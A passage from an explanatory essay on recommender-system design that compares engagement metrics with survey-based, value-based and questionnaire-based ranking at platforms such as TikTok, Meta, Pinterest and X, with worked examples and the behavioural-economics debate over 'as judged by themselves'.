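A critic who accepts this can still question the assumption that every video in the second phase of the session is worth nothing. Tired people may get some rest from idle scrolling. If each surplus video in the table were worth 0.5, the user at p = 0.9 would get a benefit of 5.5 instead of 1. The harm would disappear completely only if a surplus video were worth as much as the alternative, but its size depends heavily on the value of a surplus video, which the model sets to zero.

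The model also assumes that users correctly predict the average visit and stay away when it isn't worthwhile, which seems optimistic. If people underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep visiting after the benefit has turned negative, and retention will be an even worse guide than the model implies. The model also leaves out habit, in which today's use affects how much someone wants the app tomorrow. Above all, Kleinberg and colleagues don't measure p for any real platform, so they show how a well-meaning company could mistake compulsion for enjoyment but not how often this happens.

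### Inferring value from when people return

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, propose a way to separate impulse from value without asking users. They find it unsatisfactory that users in the Kleinberg model either come or don't come. In their model, each visit changes how soon the user is likely to return, and the type of content determines how long this effect lasts. A moreish session makes another visit more likely for a short time, while a valuable session has an effect that is weaker at first but lasts longer.

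They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists could use the same kind of model for aftershocks. In simplified notation, the user's rate of return at a given moment is

μ + Σ (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits. The sum runs over all past visits, and s is the time since each one. For each visit, a₁ depends on how well the content suited the user's impulses, and a₂ on how well it suited their considered interests. b₁ and b₂ determine how quickly these two effects fade. In most of the simulations b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1, so after one unit of time less than 2% of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37% of the effect from considered interests.

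The system uses what the user saw in each session and when they came back to search for the parameter values that make this pattern of visits most likely. It can then rank items by the part of the user's taste that has the lasting effect. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the system can recover both parts, impulse and value, from enough data. In their simulations, ranking by value alone achieved the highest benefit possible. Ranking by a mix of the two achieved only about half as much, even when they conflicted only slightly.

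This proposal is attractive to defenders of engagement because it allows for misleading clicks while still relying entirely on behaviour. But it depends on impulsive effects fading faster than valuable ones. When Agarwal and colleagues set the two rates equal, their estimates of the user's tastes became very inaccurate. Someone who checks an app every morning for years out of habit would look like someone who gets lasting value from it. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, and they cite evidence that benefit and long-term retention go together on average. That evidence is somewhat reassuring about users as a whole, but less so about the users critics worry about most.

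The proof also assumes that what the platform shows in a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but real feeds change constantly in response to earlier visits. The method also seems to need a great deal of data. The experiment on fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The paper's proposed solution is to pool users who behave alike, but two people can behave alike for different reasons, which is the problem the method is supposed to solve. The tests used only artificial data generated by the paper's own model, so they don't show whether real return times contain the signal.

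### Losing benefit without any impulsiveness

Engagement can also mislead a platform about people who know exactly what they want and always choose it, because each click counts the same, however much the person values the item.

A hypothetical film service shows each new member two films. A popular film has a 50% chance of suiting any member on a given evening, and is worth 1 to them if it does. A niche film, such as a silent comedy, is worth nothing to 95% of members. It has an 80% chance of suiting each of the other 5%, and is worth 10 to them if it does. Members always choose the better of the suitable films, and the service doesn't know in advance which members are in the 5%.

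| What the service shows | Members who watch something | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular films to everyone | 75% | 0.75 |
| One popular and one niche film to everyone | 52% | 0.88 |
| Two niche films to known enthusiasts, two popular films to the rest | 76% | 1.19 |

A service that wants the most viewing tonight will show everyone two popular films and never discover the enthusiasts. To find them, it would have to show everyone one film of each kind for a while, and viewing would drop from 75% to 52%. Once it knew who they were, viewing would rise to 76%. An impatient company would not run this trial to gain one percentage point of engagement, even though the average benefit to members would rise by more than half.

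A more patient company can justify a short trial, because the small gain in viewing continues for as long as the enthusiasts remain members. It can also show a popular film beside the niche one, so most members still have something to watch during the trial. Or it can ask people when they join whether they like silent comedies.

The example assumes that a viewing worth 10 looks the same in the behavioural data as a viewing worth 1. A defender of engagement can reject this, since enthusiasts finish the film, look for others like it and tell their friends. The argument weakens as the behavioural data gets richer. Averaging also lets a large gain for a few members offset small losses to many. During the trial, 95% of members are worse off, with an average benefit of 0.5 instead of 0.75. Someone who objects to adding up benefits across people could defend the two popular films as what most members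 would choose.

### Why a worthy feed can fail

Even if engagement measures the wrong thing, recommending only what people value most on reflection can fail. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) explains why with a story about one of its authors, whose first DVD order from Netflix was the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*. The author returned the disc unwatched four months later and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

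In the model, every item has an enrichment value, u, and a temptation value, v. Users choose the option with the highest score, λu + (1 − λ)v, where λ is the weight they give to enrichment. The options always include something outside the platform.

Suppose λ, the weight a user's choices give to enrichment, is 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for temptation. A documentary with 9 for enrichment and 1 for temptation scores 3.4. A good drama with 6 for both scores 6. A game on the user's phone, with 2 for enrichment and 7 for temptation, scores 5.5. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user plays the game and gets an enrichment of 2. If it recommends the drama, the user watches it and gets 6. The platform therefore has to consider what people will choose, even if its only aim is to enrich them.

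If a user has something better to do than anything on the platform, such as a student who is putting off revision, the best recommendation may be something dull, or nothing at all. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies a similar rule to outings in a simulation, where the system can make no recommendation if a trip is unlikely to be worth the journey.

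Anwar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. It did better than methods that used only past choices or only enrichment. They think it suits YouTube and Netflix better than Facebook or X, where people have little chance to decline a post because they take it in almost as soon as they see it.

The method needs ratings as well as choices to estimate enrichment. It assumes only that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating usually involves more reflection. Temptation can still affect the ratings. This assumption is much weaker than the claim that people always know what is good for them, and anyone who wants to rank by survey answers has to assume nearly this much.

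Netflix's old star ratings are consistent with the assumption that what users say shows what they would want on reflection, but they are equally consistent with members rating films for their prestige. If members did the latter, a service that ranked by those ratings would recommend films they had no particular wish to see, even on reflection.

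## How survey answers are turned into a ranking

A platform that wants to rank by what users say has very few survey answers to work with. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), who work at TikTok, report in *USM* that surveys accompany fewer than one in 10,000 video views there. Nearly everything that such a system treats as a user's opinion is therefore a guess at what the user would have said. Even so, five of the seven platforms at the workshop on non-engagement signals were already using item-level surveys, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

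To rank a whole feed using a few survey answers, a company chooses a question and asks it of randomly selected users about randomly selected posts. It then corrects for some users being more likely to answer than others, trains a model to predict the missing answers, and decides how much weight the predictions should get in the ranking.

### Choosing a question and a sample

Some questions suit a survey better than others. Kapil, Giemza and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, argue that a company should pay reviewers to judge fairly objective matters, such as whether an image breaks the rules. At the other extreme, one person's view of whether an image is relevant to them reveals little about anybody else. Pinterest wanted a score for each image that would hold for the average user, so it asked about something in between: "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?" (A Pin is an image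 that users can save to a collection.)

TikTok asks viewers in one survey whether they liked a video and in another whether the video is suitable for TikTok. Viewers who answer "no" or "only for 18+" to the second then see a list of reasons that includes sexual content, violence and spam, but also lack of interest. Answers also depend on wording, so two platforms that both rank by surveys may be measuring quite different things.

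In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues explain that Meta's surveys can appear after any video in the feed, whether the user watched, liked or skipped it. If Meta asked only about videos that people finished, it would learn nothing about the ones they abandoned. The question, which users can dismiss, appears straight after the video, below a thumbnail that replays it.

Surveying a random sample of views overrepresents heavy users. Somebody who watches 200 videos a day is 20 times as likely to get a survey as somebody who watches 10, so a platform that wants every user to count equally has to correct for this. These surveys also can't cover videos that the algorithm has never shown to anyone.

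### Correcting for who answers

Even if a platform asks the right people, many will ignore the question. Suppose half of a platform's users are heavy users and half are light. The platform asks 1,000 of each about reaction clips, and another 1,000 of each about repair guides. Heavy users answer 20% of the time and light users only 5%, so each type of video gets 200 answers from heavy users and 50 from light users.

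| | Reaction clips | Repair guides |
|---|---|---|
| "Worth my time", out of 200 heavy users | 160 | 120 |
| "Worth my time", out of 50 light users | 20 | 40 |
| Approval if every answer counts once | 72% | 64% |
| Approval after weighting | 60% | 70% |

If every answer counts once, reaction clips win, because heavy users like them and supply four-fifths of the answers. The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, gives each answer a weight of one divided by the probability that this kind of person would answer. A heavy user's answer therefore counts 1/0.20 = 5 times, and a light user's 1/0.05 = 20 times. For the repair guides, this gives

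(120 × 5 + 40 × 20) / (200 × 5 + 50 × 20) = 1,400 / 2,000 = 70%

The guides now come out ahead, though nobody has changed their mind.

The correction makes the results less precise, because one light user who presses the wrong button now counts as 20 people. By a standard approximation, the 250 weighted answers are about as precise as 160 equally weighted ones. Bakhshi and colleagues trim extreme weights for this kind of reason.

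Weighting also assumes that light users who answer resemble light users who don't. Suppose only half of the light users who didn't answer would have called the repair guides worth their time, compared with 80% of those who did. Approval among all 2,000 people would then be about 56%, below the figure for the reaction clips, but the weighted estimate would still be 70%. Collecting more answers from the same kind of respondents wouldn't reveal the mistake.

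In practice, platforms use many characteristics instead of two groups. TikTok trains a separate model to predict whether a user will submit an answer, and one of its most important inputs is how many surveys the user has submitted before. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of weighting using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. Weighting raised the AUC for predicting viewers' answers about whether they liked a video from 0.742 to 0.766, and from 0.71 to 0.855 among the quarter of users least likely to answer. But the company could test this only on users who did answer, so how well the predictions work for people who never respond is unknown.

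### Predicting the answers that nobody gave

The platform next trains a model to predict how a given user would answer survey questions about a given post. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, though it could do better in some cases. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no relationship.

At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Suppose predictions and answers both follow a bell curve. A post whose prediction is one SD higher than another's will then get the better answer only about 56% of the time. Engagement predictions are also weak for individual posts. But a feed selects a few posts from hundreds, which makes a weak prediction more useful. The tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get answers about 0.35 SD above average.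 The model can therefore improve a feed even if it is wrong about many of the posts in it.

Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others. A model that predicts opinions about cat videos well may do badly on politics, so the company may need to run extra surveys where its predictions are poor.

TikTok has few survey answers, so it trains two models to make more use of them. A "teacher" model learns from the real answers, and its inputs include what the viewer did after watching, such as liking, disliking or reporting the video. It then estimates answers for the views without a survey, and TikTok discards the least certain estimates. A "student" model trains on the remaining estimates and the real answers. The student can't use the viewer's reaction as an input because it has to score a video before the viewer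 has seen it.

Many of the "survey answers" the student model learns from are therefore the teacher model's predictions, based on likes, dislikes and reports. The ranking still depends indirectly on behaviour, as a defender of engagement might fairly point out, but the company now uses real survey answers to decide what that behaviour means instead of assuming that every like shows the same satisfaction.

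In TikTok's live tests, the teacher-student method cut dislikes by 2.27% and reports by 1.47%. Because users can dislike or report any video, these figures don't depend on who answers surveys. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may answer at random, a problem they leave to future work.

Pinterest's model predicts the average user's rating of an image, so the image gets the same score for everyone. The company collected at least ten ratings for each of 5,000 images, 1,000 from each of five subject areas such as art and home decor. It then trained a small network to predict which of two images from the same area had the higher average. Pairing images within each area provides about 2.5 million comparisons, though these are far from independent, since each image appears in 999 of them. Kapil and colleagues report fewer sessions with low-quality content and more in which people found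 what they were looking for. However, averaging the ratings turns the survey into a quality metric, so an image that most people find ugly will score low even for the minority who love it.

### Setting the weight

Finally, the system adds the prediction to the value formula. TikTok's formula has a weighted term for each of several survey answers, as well as for likes, follows and other actions. The app shows the eight to ten videos with the highest scores. Some of the survey answers are complaints, such as "I don't like it", so their weights need to be negative to lower a video's score.

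A weak prediction needs a large weight to make much difference to the ranking. If half of all answers are "yes" and a well-calibrated model's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with the answers, its predictions will typically differ from 50% by only about 10 percentage points. In the earlier example of the referee row and the brake repair, the predicted survey answers differed by 40 points, so any weight above 1.25 put the repair first. If they had differed by 10 points, the weight would have had to exceed 5.

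Meta has also tried adjusting scores only when the predicted survey answer is fairly certain. Bakhshi and colleagues describe a model trained on a different question, whether people would come back for similar posts. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and a penalty that grows as the probability falls below 0.38. Between those values, its score doesn't change. Meta set the thresholds so that about 80% of the predictions behind a bonus would be right, but only 60% of those behind a penalty.

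### Meta's survey model for Reels

The fullest public account of these steps at one company describes the User True Interest Survey model, which Meta built for Facebook's short videos. Each day, Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" and collects thousands of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then reduces each one to a yes or a no, which makes them easier to model and less noisy. Meta doesn't give the cut-off, so it's unclear whether a 3 counts as a yes or a no.

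A few thousand answers a day are not much data for training a model as large as Facebook's main ranking model. Meta therefore trained a small extra layer that takes the main model's predictions as inputs, along with new features describing the user's behaviour, the video and the user's interests. The layer predicts the probability that the viewer would say the video matched their interests. If people often finish a certain kind of video but then say it didn't interest them, the layer can learn to give less weight to finishing it.

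In the last stage of ranking, Meta uses this output as one more input to the value formula. A high score gives a video "a modest boost", and a low score moves it down. Meta also uses the model to rebuild its profile of each user's interests and to train the systems that gather candidate videos. This earlier step matters because the boost can only help videos that are already candidates.

Meta first tested the model on survey answers it had already collected. It compared the model with an older rule for guessing people's interests:

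| | What it measures | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all its verdicts that agreed with the viewer | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Of the videos it called a match, the share that viewers also called a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Of the videos that viewers called a match, the share it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The improvement is large, but the old rule performed poorly. Together, the three measures imply that viewers called about 39% of the videos a match, so always predicting "no match" would have been correct about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. Even with the new model, more than a third of the predicted matches don't interest the viewer. The 48.3% describes only the old rule, not Facebook's whole feed, which used many other predictions.

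The abstract of a paper by Mengxi Lv and six co-authors includes some of the reasons the old rule failed. The paper was part of the Wednesday Poster Session at ACM RecSys, an academic conference on recommender systems, in September 2025. Rules of this kind sort content into clusters and infer a person's interests from the clusters they have engaged with. This can create a loop in which someone watches a few football clips, gets more of them, watches some of those, and so appears ever more interested in football.

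Meta then ran a live test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. If the 5.4% is a relative increase and a "high" rating means the same as a match in the earlier test, the share of matches would have risen from about 39% to 41%.

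Meta trained the model to predict answers to a survey, then judged it partly by answers to the same survey. The better ratings show that the predictions worked on real feeds, which an offline test could not have shown. But they don't show that Meta asked the right question, because training on a poor question could also have improved the ratings. Engagement and retention also increased, which is more independent evidence, although these are outcomes the company wanted anyway.

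The question is also narrow, because it asks only whether a video matches the user's interests. A man trying to give up gambling could truthfully say that a video of betting tips matches his interests "a great deal", and the model would then learn to find him more of them. His answer is a stated preference, but it conflicts with his ideal preference. Lv and colleagues want users to feel that "this app knows me!", but an app can know someone well without being good for them. Matching interests may also do little to bring people back. When Bakhshi and colleagues added answers to this question to a model that predicted who would return the next day, its accuracy rose only from 78.0% to 78.2%, which was not statistically significant.

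### Treating value as a hidden quantity

A platform can also estimate value without running a survey, if it has one signal whose meaning it trusts. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) borrow this idea from psychology, where researchers use what they can observe to infer hidden traits such as intelligence. They assume that each recommendation either has value to the user or doesn't, and treat clicks, replies and retweets as imperfect evidence of that value. This study is separate from Milli's comparison of Twitter feeds.

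Their trusted signal, which they call the anchor, is Twitter's "See less often" button. They assume that nobody presses it on something they value. It then becomes possible to work out what other actions mean from how often people press the button after taking them. In simplified form,

probability of no value, given an action = button rate after the action / button rate after the action when there is no value

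Suppose people press the button on 1.8% of the notifications they open, and only on worthless ones, of which they press it on 6%. Then 1.8/6 = 30% of opened notifications were worthless, and the other 70% had value. If people pressed the button on only 0.3% of the notifications they retweeted, and still on 6% of the worthless ones, the chance that a retweeted notification had value would be 95%.

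Nobody can observe the 6%, so Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with others that an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that none of the random notifications had value and that half of the chosen ones did. They describe the method as a rough heuristic to be used with care. If the algorithm had been built to attract clicks, for example, people might click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value.

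They tried the method on three days of data about notifications recommending tweets, which covered millions of users. An early version failed in an instructive way. People often open a notification before they reject it, because they need to see what it is. The model didn't allow for this, so it treated opening a notification as a sign of dislike. In the invented example, the mistake would be like using the button rate for all worthless notifications, opened or not. If that rate were 2%, the model would conclude that 1.8/2 = 90% of opened notifications were worthless. Once Milli and colleagues added the link between opening and rejecting, the estimates became much more plausible:

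| What the user did | Estimated probability of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The starting assumption was 0.50, so the failed version counted nearly all of these actions as evidence against value.

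The final model can also account for combinations of actions. If someone opens a notification from their home screen and then spends a long time on Twitter, the probability of value is 0.91. If they were already in the app when they clicked it, the probability for the same long visit is only 0.64, since they might have stayed anyway. The usual weighted sum adds the same amount for a long visit in both cases. The company can refit the model when habits change, for instance after videos start to play automatically and "watched the video" comes to mean less.

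However, the anchor largely determines what "value" means. People sometimes reply because they are angry, as Milli and colleagues note, yet their model treats a reply as strong evidence of value. An angry user who replies and never presses "See less often" looks satisfied. With this anchor, the model measures something closer to "the user didn't reject it" than to "the user was glad to have seen it", and it relies on a button that few people may press. Twitter's favourite button, the obvious positive anchor, was also an imperfect measure of value because people used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

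Milli and colleagues deliberately reported no engagement results, because engagement can't validate a measure that is supposed to differ from it. They instead checked whether the relationships inside the model made sense. They suggested comparing the model's estimates with users' survey answers but didn't do so in the paper, so the ordering in the table is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Ranking by a values questionnaire

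Buttons like "See less often" and surveys about posts both collect reactions to what the platform has already shown. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead asked users about their values. In their first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in the 57-item questionnaire that measures the 19 Schwartz values, and the researchers re-ranked each participant's own feed to match the results.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read each post, including its images and links, and scored how strongly it expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Each user has a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and a post's score is the sum of its value scores multiplied by those weights. Suppose a user's weights are 1 for Caring and −0.5 for Achievement. A post thanking a hospital's volunteers, with 5 for Caring and 2 for Achievement, scores 5 − 1 = 4. A post announcing a promotion, with 1 for Caring and 6 for Achievement,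 scores 1 − 3 = −2, so it ranks much lower. The formula doesn't use engagement, but every post came from X's "For you" tab, so X's algorithm had already selected it.

People often disagree about which values a post expresses, so the researchers compared GPT-4o with human raters on 4,562 posts. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single rater's scores differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07 points.

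The first experiment used one value at a time. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a value near the top of their questionnaire results. They had to say which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7% for Caring but 47.1% for what the questionnaire calls interpersonal conformity (avoiding upsetting or harming other people).

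A second experiment, with 250 people, replaced the questionnaire's weights with sliders that participants set themselves. Some could move only one slider, others up to five, and others all 19. Participants who changed one value recognised the feed they had designed 72.6% of the time. Those who changed more than one recognised theirs 61.5% of the time, only somewhat more often than by guessing. This is a problem for the method because most people care about more than one value.

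The second experiment also tested whether a person's values are a good guide to the feed they want. All participants had filled in the questionnaire, so the researchers could compare its results with the slider settings of the 47 people who could move every slider. The average correlation was 0.39. People tend to ask for posts that express their own values, but a platform that relied on the questionnaire alone would often misjudge what they want. For example, someone may value tradition highly in their home life but not want to read about it on X.

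The order of posts in the feeds that these 47 people designed was almost unrelated to X's order, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That is a stronger claim than the average supports, since sorting the posts alphabetically would probably also give a figure near zero. The kinds of posts that moved are more informative. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's order, while the redesigned feeds gave the biggest boost to values concerned with other people's welfare.

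Each experiment lasted a single session, and neither had participants use the new feed over time. Recognising a feed also doesn't mean preferring it, since a person could easily pick out the feed with more Caring in it and still go back to the other one.

Some people may also want things that the 19 values don't cover, such as humour. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025), a related project with several of the same researchers, replaces the questionnaire with a library of 78 values that users choose from. The researchers began with 145 values from six published lists, removed those that a model couldn't identify in a single post, such as diversity of content, and then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts. A browser extension re-ranks the user's X feed by the values they pick. The researchers interviewed 12 people who had tried it and ran an experiment with 257 others.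 In the experiment, people given the full library could describe what they wanted more precisely than people given the values from only one of the six lists. But the library doesn't record which values conflict, so someone can ask for more of two things that rarely appear in the same post.

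## The objection that the designer's reading replaces the user's

Suppose a nurse comes home from a late shift and watches six videos about a celebrity divorce. The nurse will probably say no if the app asks at midnight whether the videos were worth the time, but might say yes if it asks on Sunday whether they helped after a bad day. The nurse contributes only one tap, while staff at the company decide which question to ask and when, whether a 3 out of 5 counts as approval, how to guess the answers of the majority of users who never give any, and how far a low score should push a video down the feed.

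Critics conclude that the "user's ideals" behind such a feed are partly the designers' own work, and that appealing to users makes the designers harder to challenge. If a company demotes gossip because its staff find it vulgar, people who like gossip can object to the staff's taste. Objecting is harder when the company says "users told us" gossip wasn't worth their time, because it then claims to speak for the people who are objecting.

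Much of this argument comes from an older dispute among economists, about canteens and pension plans.

### Better off, "as judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that governments and firms should steer people towards better choices without removing any options. One of their examples is a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever food is displayed prominently. Some food has to go in the prominent spots, so the cafeteria's director influences what people eat, intentionally or not. Thaler and Sunstein wanted such steering to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", not just by the director.

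A feed is much like that counter, since some post has to come first. Ranking by survey answers looks like a direct use of Thaler and Sunstein's standard, because the users do the judging. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) explains that the standard works better in some cases than in others. It is easy to apply to a heart patient who wants to take his pills, sometimes forgets, and is glad when his doctor texts him reminders. It also works for a smoker who wishes he could stop. It is harder to apply to a woman who would be just as content with a cheap health plan as with an expensive one, as long as it was the default, because she will say she is better off with whichever plan she gets.

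Feeds have users of all these kinds. Someone who missed a friend's wedding announcement resembles the forgetful patient, and Goodrow, up late with random videos instead of a language course, resembles the smoker. But much ordinary scrolling is probably more like the health plan. Someone who would be equally pleased after an evening of gardening videos or football clips will approve of either feed in a survey, so the designer still has to pick one. Sunstein accepts that in such cases the standard only rules out options the person would dislike. To choose among the rest, someone has to study people's welfare directly or look at what well-informed people actively choose.

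Sunstein and Thaler embrace a mild paternalism about means, and Sunstein doesn't use the standard to deny it. His example is a satnav, which is better than the driver at finding a route but lets the driver choose the destination. The comparison is awkward for survey-based ranking because a driver enters the destination directly, while a platform usually infers what a user wants from other users' survey answers.

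The economist Robert Sugden doubted that many people think they have a problem with self-control. Sunstein therefore asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and 70% agreed that they had one. In his reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), Sugden pointed out that the question covered any such problem, large or small, in any part of life. It also began by telling respondents that "many people believe" they have one, which Sugden called a classic nudge in itself. He suggested looking instead at how many people use tools that restrain them, and cited a British betting firm whose "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly 0.1% of its 2.7 million online users. Few people change settings of any kind, so Sugden's test may undercount people who see themselves as having a problem by as much as Sunstein's survey overcounted them. Their disagreement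 about what people want for themselves became one about how to word a survey, which is also a practical problem for platforms.

### The search for a rational self

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the reasoning behind the standard. When somebody's choices change with things that shouldn't matter, many behavioural economists treat some of those choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They think it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

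One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see a good reason for the difference, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, so we can't tell which answer to correct.

Their other example is more relevant to feeds. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the delivery time was the same. People are supposed to choose more thoughtfully when they choose ahead, which is why the experiments on films that people mean to watch compared choices for now with choices for later. The snack experiment suggests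 that choices for later also depend on how people feel when they make them. If a platform asks people at bedtime what they would like from tomorrow's feed, their answers will reflect how they feel at bedtime.

Infante and colleagues then imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but knows everything relevant, never miscalculates and has complete self-control. If SuperReasoner's reasons favoured the fruit, he would take it wherever it stood. But he might weigh the pleasure of the cake against the benefits of the fruit and find that his reasons didn't settle the matter. He could then take whichever was in front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. In that case Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit for the director to discover.

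The same doubt applies to the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, which treats the deliberating side of a person as the real user. Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast system and a slow one, but that doesn't show that the slow one has a complete set of preferences of its own. Infante and colleagues suggest that the slow system may mostly support decisions the fast one begins. They allow that a two-sided model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. By that reasoning, the Kleinberg model is easier to justify for people who keep deleting and reinstalling an app than for people who are merely undecided between gossip and the news.

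Asking people how happy they are instead of what they want doesn't avoid the problem. Infante and colleagues point out that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give extra weight to whatever has their attention at that moment.

Other writers have tried to save the economists' approach. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification can do without an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives up purified preferences, because people construct many of their preferences as they choose, but defends another standard for when someone is choosing badly.

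Infante and colleagues propose a more modest solution, which they call regularisation. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient may have only a few inconsistent survey answers to go on. The doctor can reasonably adjust them to make them consistent, as long as nobody claims that the patient held this consistent set of preferences all along. They compare this to an economist's map of unemployment, which has to assign everyone one home address although some people have two and others have none.

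That seems about the right standard for a feed. A platform can check a forecast such as "We predict that you would give this video four stars" by asking the user. The objection does hold against "This is what you really want", which is a claim about Joe's hidden preference. Some mistakes are still uncontroversial. Infante and colleagues mention households that pay one energy supplier more than another would charge for the same product. Clickbait is perhaps the nearest example in a feed, since a person who clicks on a promised revelation and finds none didn't get what they themselves wanted.

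### Readers who see their own values

Even if people did have a true self, outsiders might be bad at recognising it. *Value Judgments and the True Self* (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014) reports three experiments on this. Participants were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. Participants with different moral values therefore disagreed about who someone was deep down. The third experiment varied whether the behaviour came from a belief or a feeling, and participants still tended to see the true self in the good behaviour.

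The participants didn't consistently treat reflection as more truly the person's own than impulse, which is how designers usually defend "ideal" preferences. They were more inclined to credit the true self with whichever side they approved of. An engineer who thinks long articles are good for people may be doing the same when deciding that a user's taste for them is the deeper preference. However, the participants were ordinary people judging someone else from a short description. A designer who asks the user has better evidence, at least until the designer has to decide which of the user's conflicting answers to believe.

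Epstein and colleagues found a similar pattern when people read social media posts. Their study, *Whose Values?*, measured how much readers agree on which of the 19 Schwartz values a post expresses. Any feed ranked by a values inventory depends on that judgment. The researchers collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans, and 1,079 other participants rated 5,211 of them. The raters first trained on four posts written to express particular values clearly, and had to pass a short test. Each then scored 30 posts from 0 to 6 on each value.

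Every rater who read a post saying that not all disabilities are visible thought it strongly expressed concern for other people, and none thought it expressed tradition. But they disagreed widely about whether it expressed humility.

To measure agreement, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by how strongly a rater saw each one in a post, then compared that ranking with another person's. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

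| Reading compared with an individual rater's | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| One other rater | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained further on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

These figures are low partly because the measure is strict. If one rater sees only caring in a post and another sees only humility, their agreement comes out slightly below zero, even though both gave a zero to the other 17 values. Epstein and colleagues therefore treat the numbers as useful mainly for comparison. Even so, GPT-4o agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, which is a concern for anyone who plans to use an off-the-shelf language model.

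Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had reported, more encouragingly, that GPT-4o's scores were closer to the average rating than a single rater's were. Both results can be true because the two studies used different measures and, more simply, because a model's scores can be close to the average rating but far from a particular reader's. A user who asks for more posts about caring presumably means posts that they themselves would call caring.

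Part of the disagreement came from what the raters valued. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. If so, there is no neutral reading for a model to learn, and a model trained on the average will learn the projections of whichever group supplied the most ratings.

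To address this, the researchers tried fitting the reading to each user. Participants answered 25 extra questions about how strongly a given post expressed a given value. To choose the questions, the researchers ran a pilot in which 51 people rated the same 30 posts, then used a statistical method to find the combinations of post and value that best captured how the raters differed. The adjustment raised agreement from 0.294 to 0.334. It helped men and Republicans more than others, perhaps because the shared reading had suited them less well. None of the 25 questions was about humility, although it was among the values that people disagreed about most.

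So the designer's reading does replace the user's here, but researchers can measure how much and have managed to reduce it. This is better than the case of Joe and the cake, where there may be nothing to measure the error against.

### Finding a question that gives the right answer

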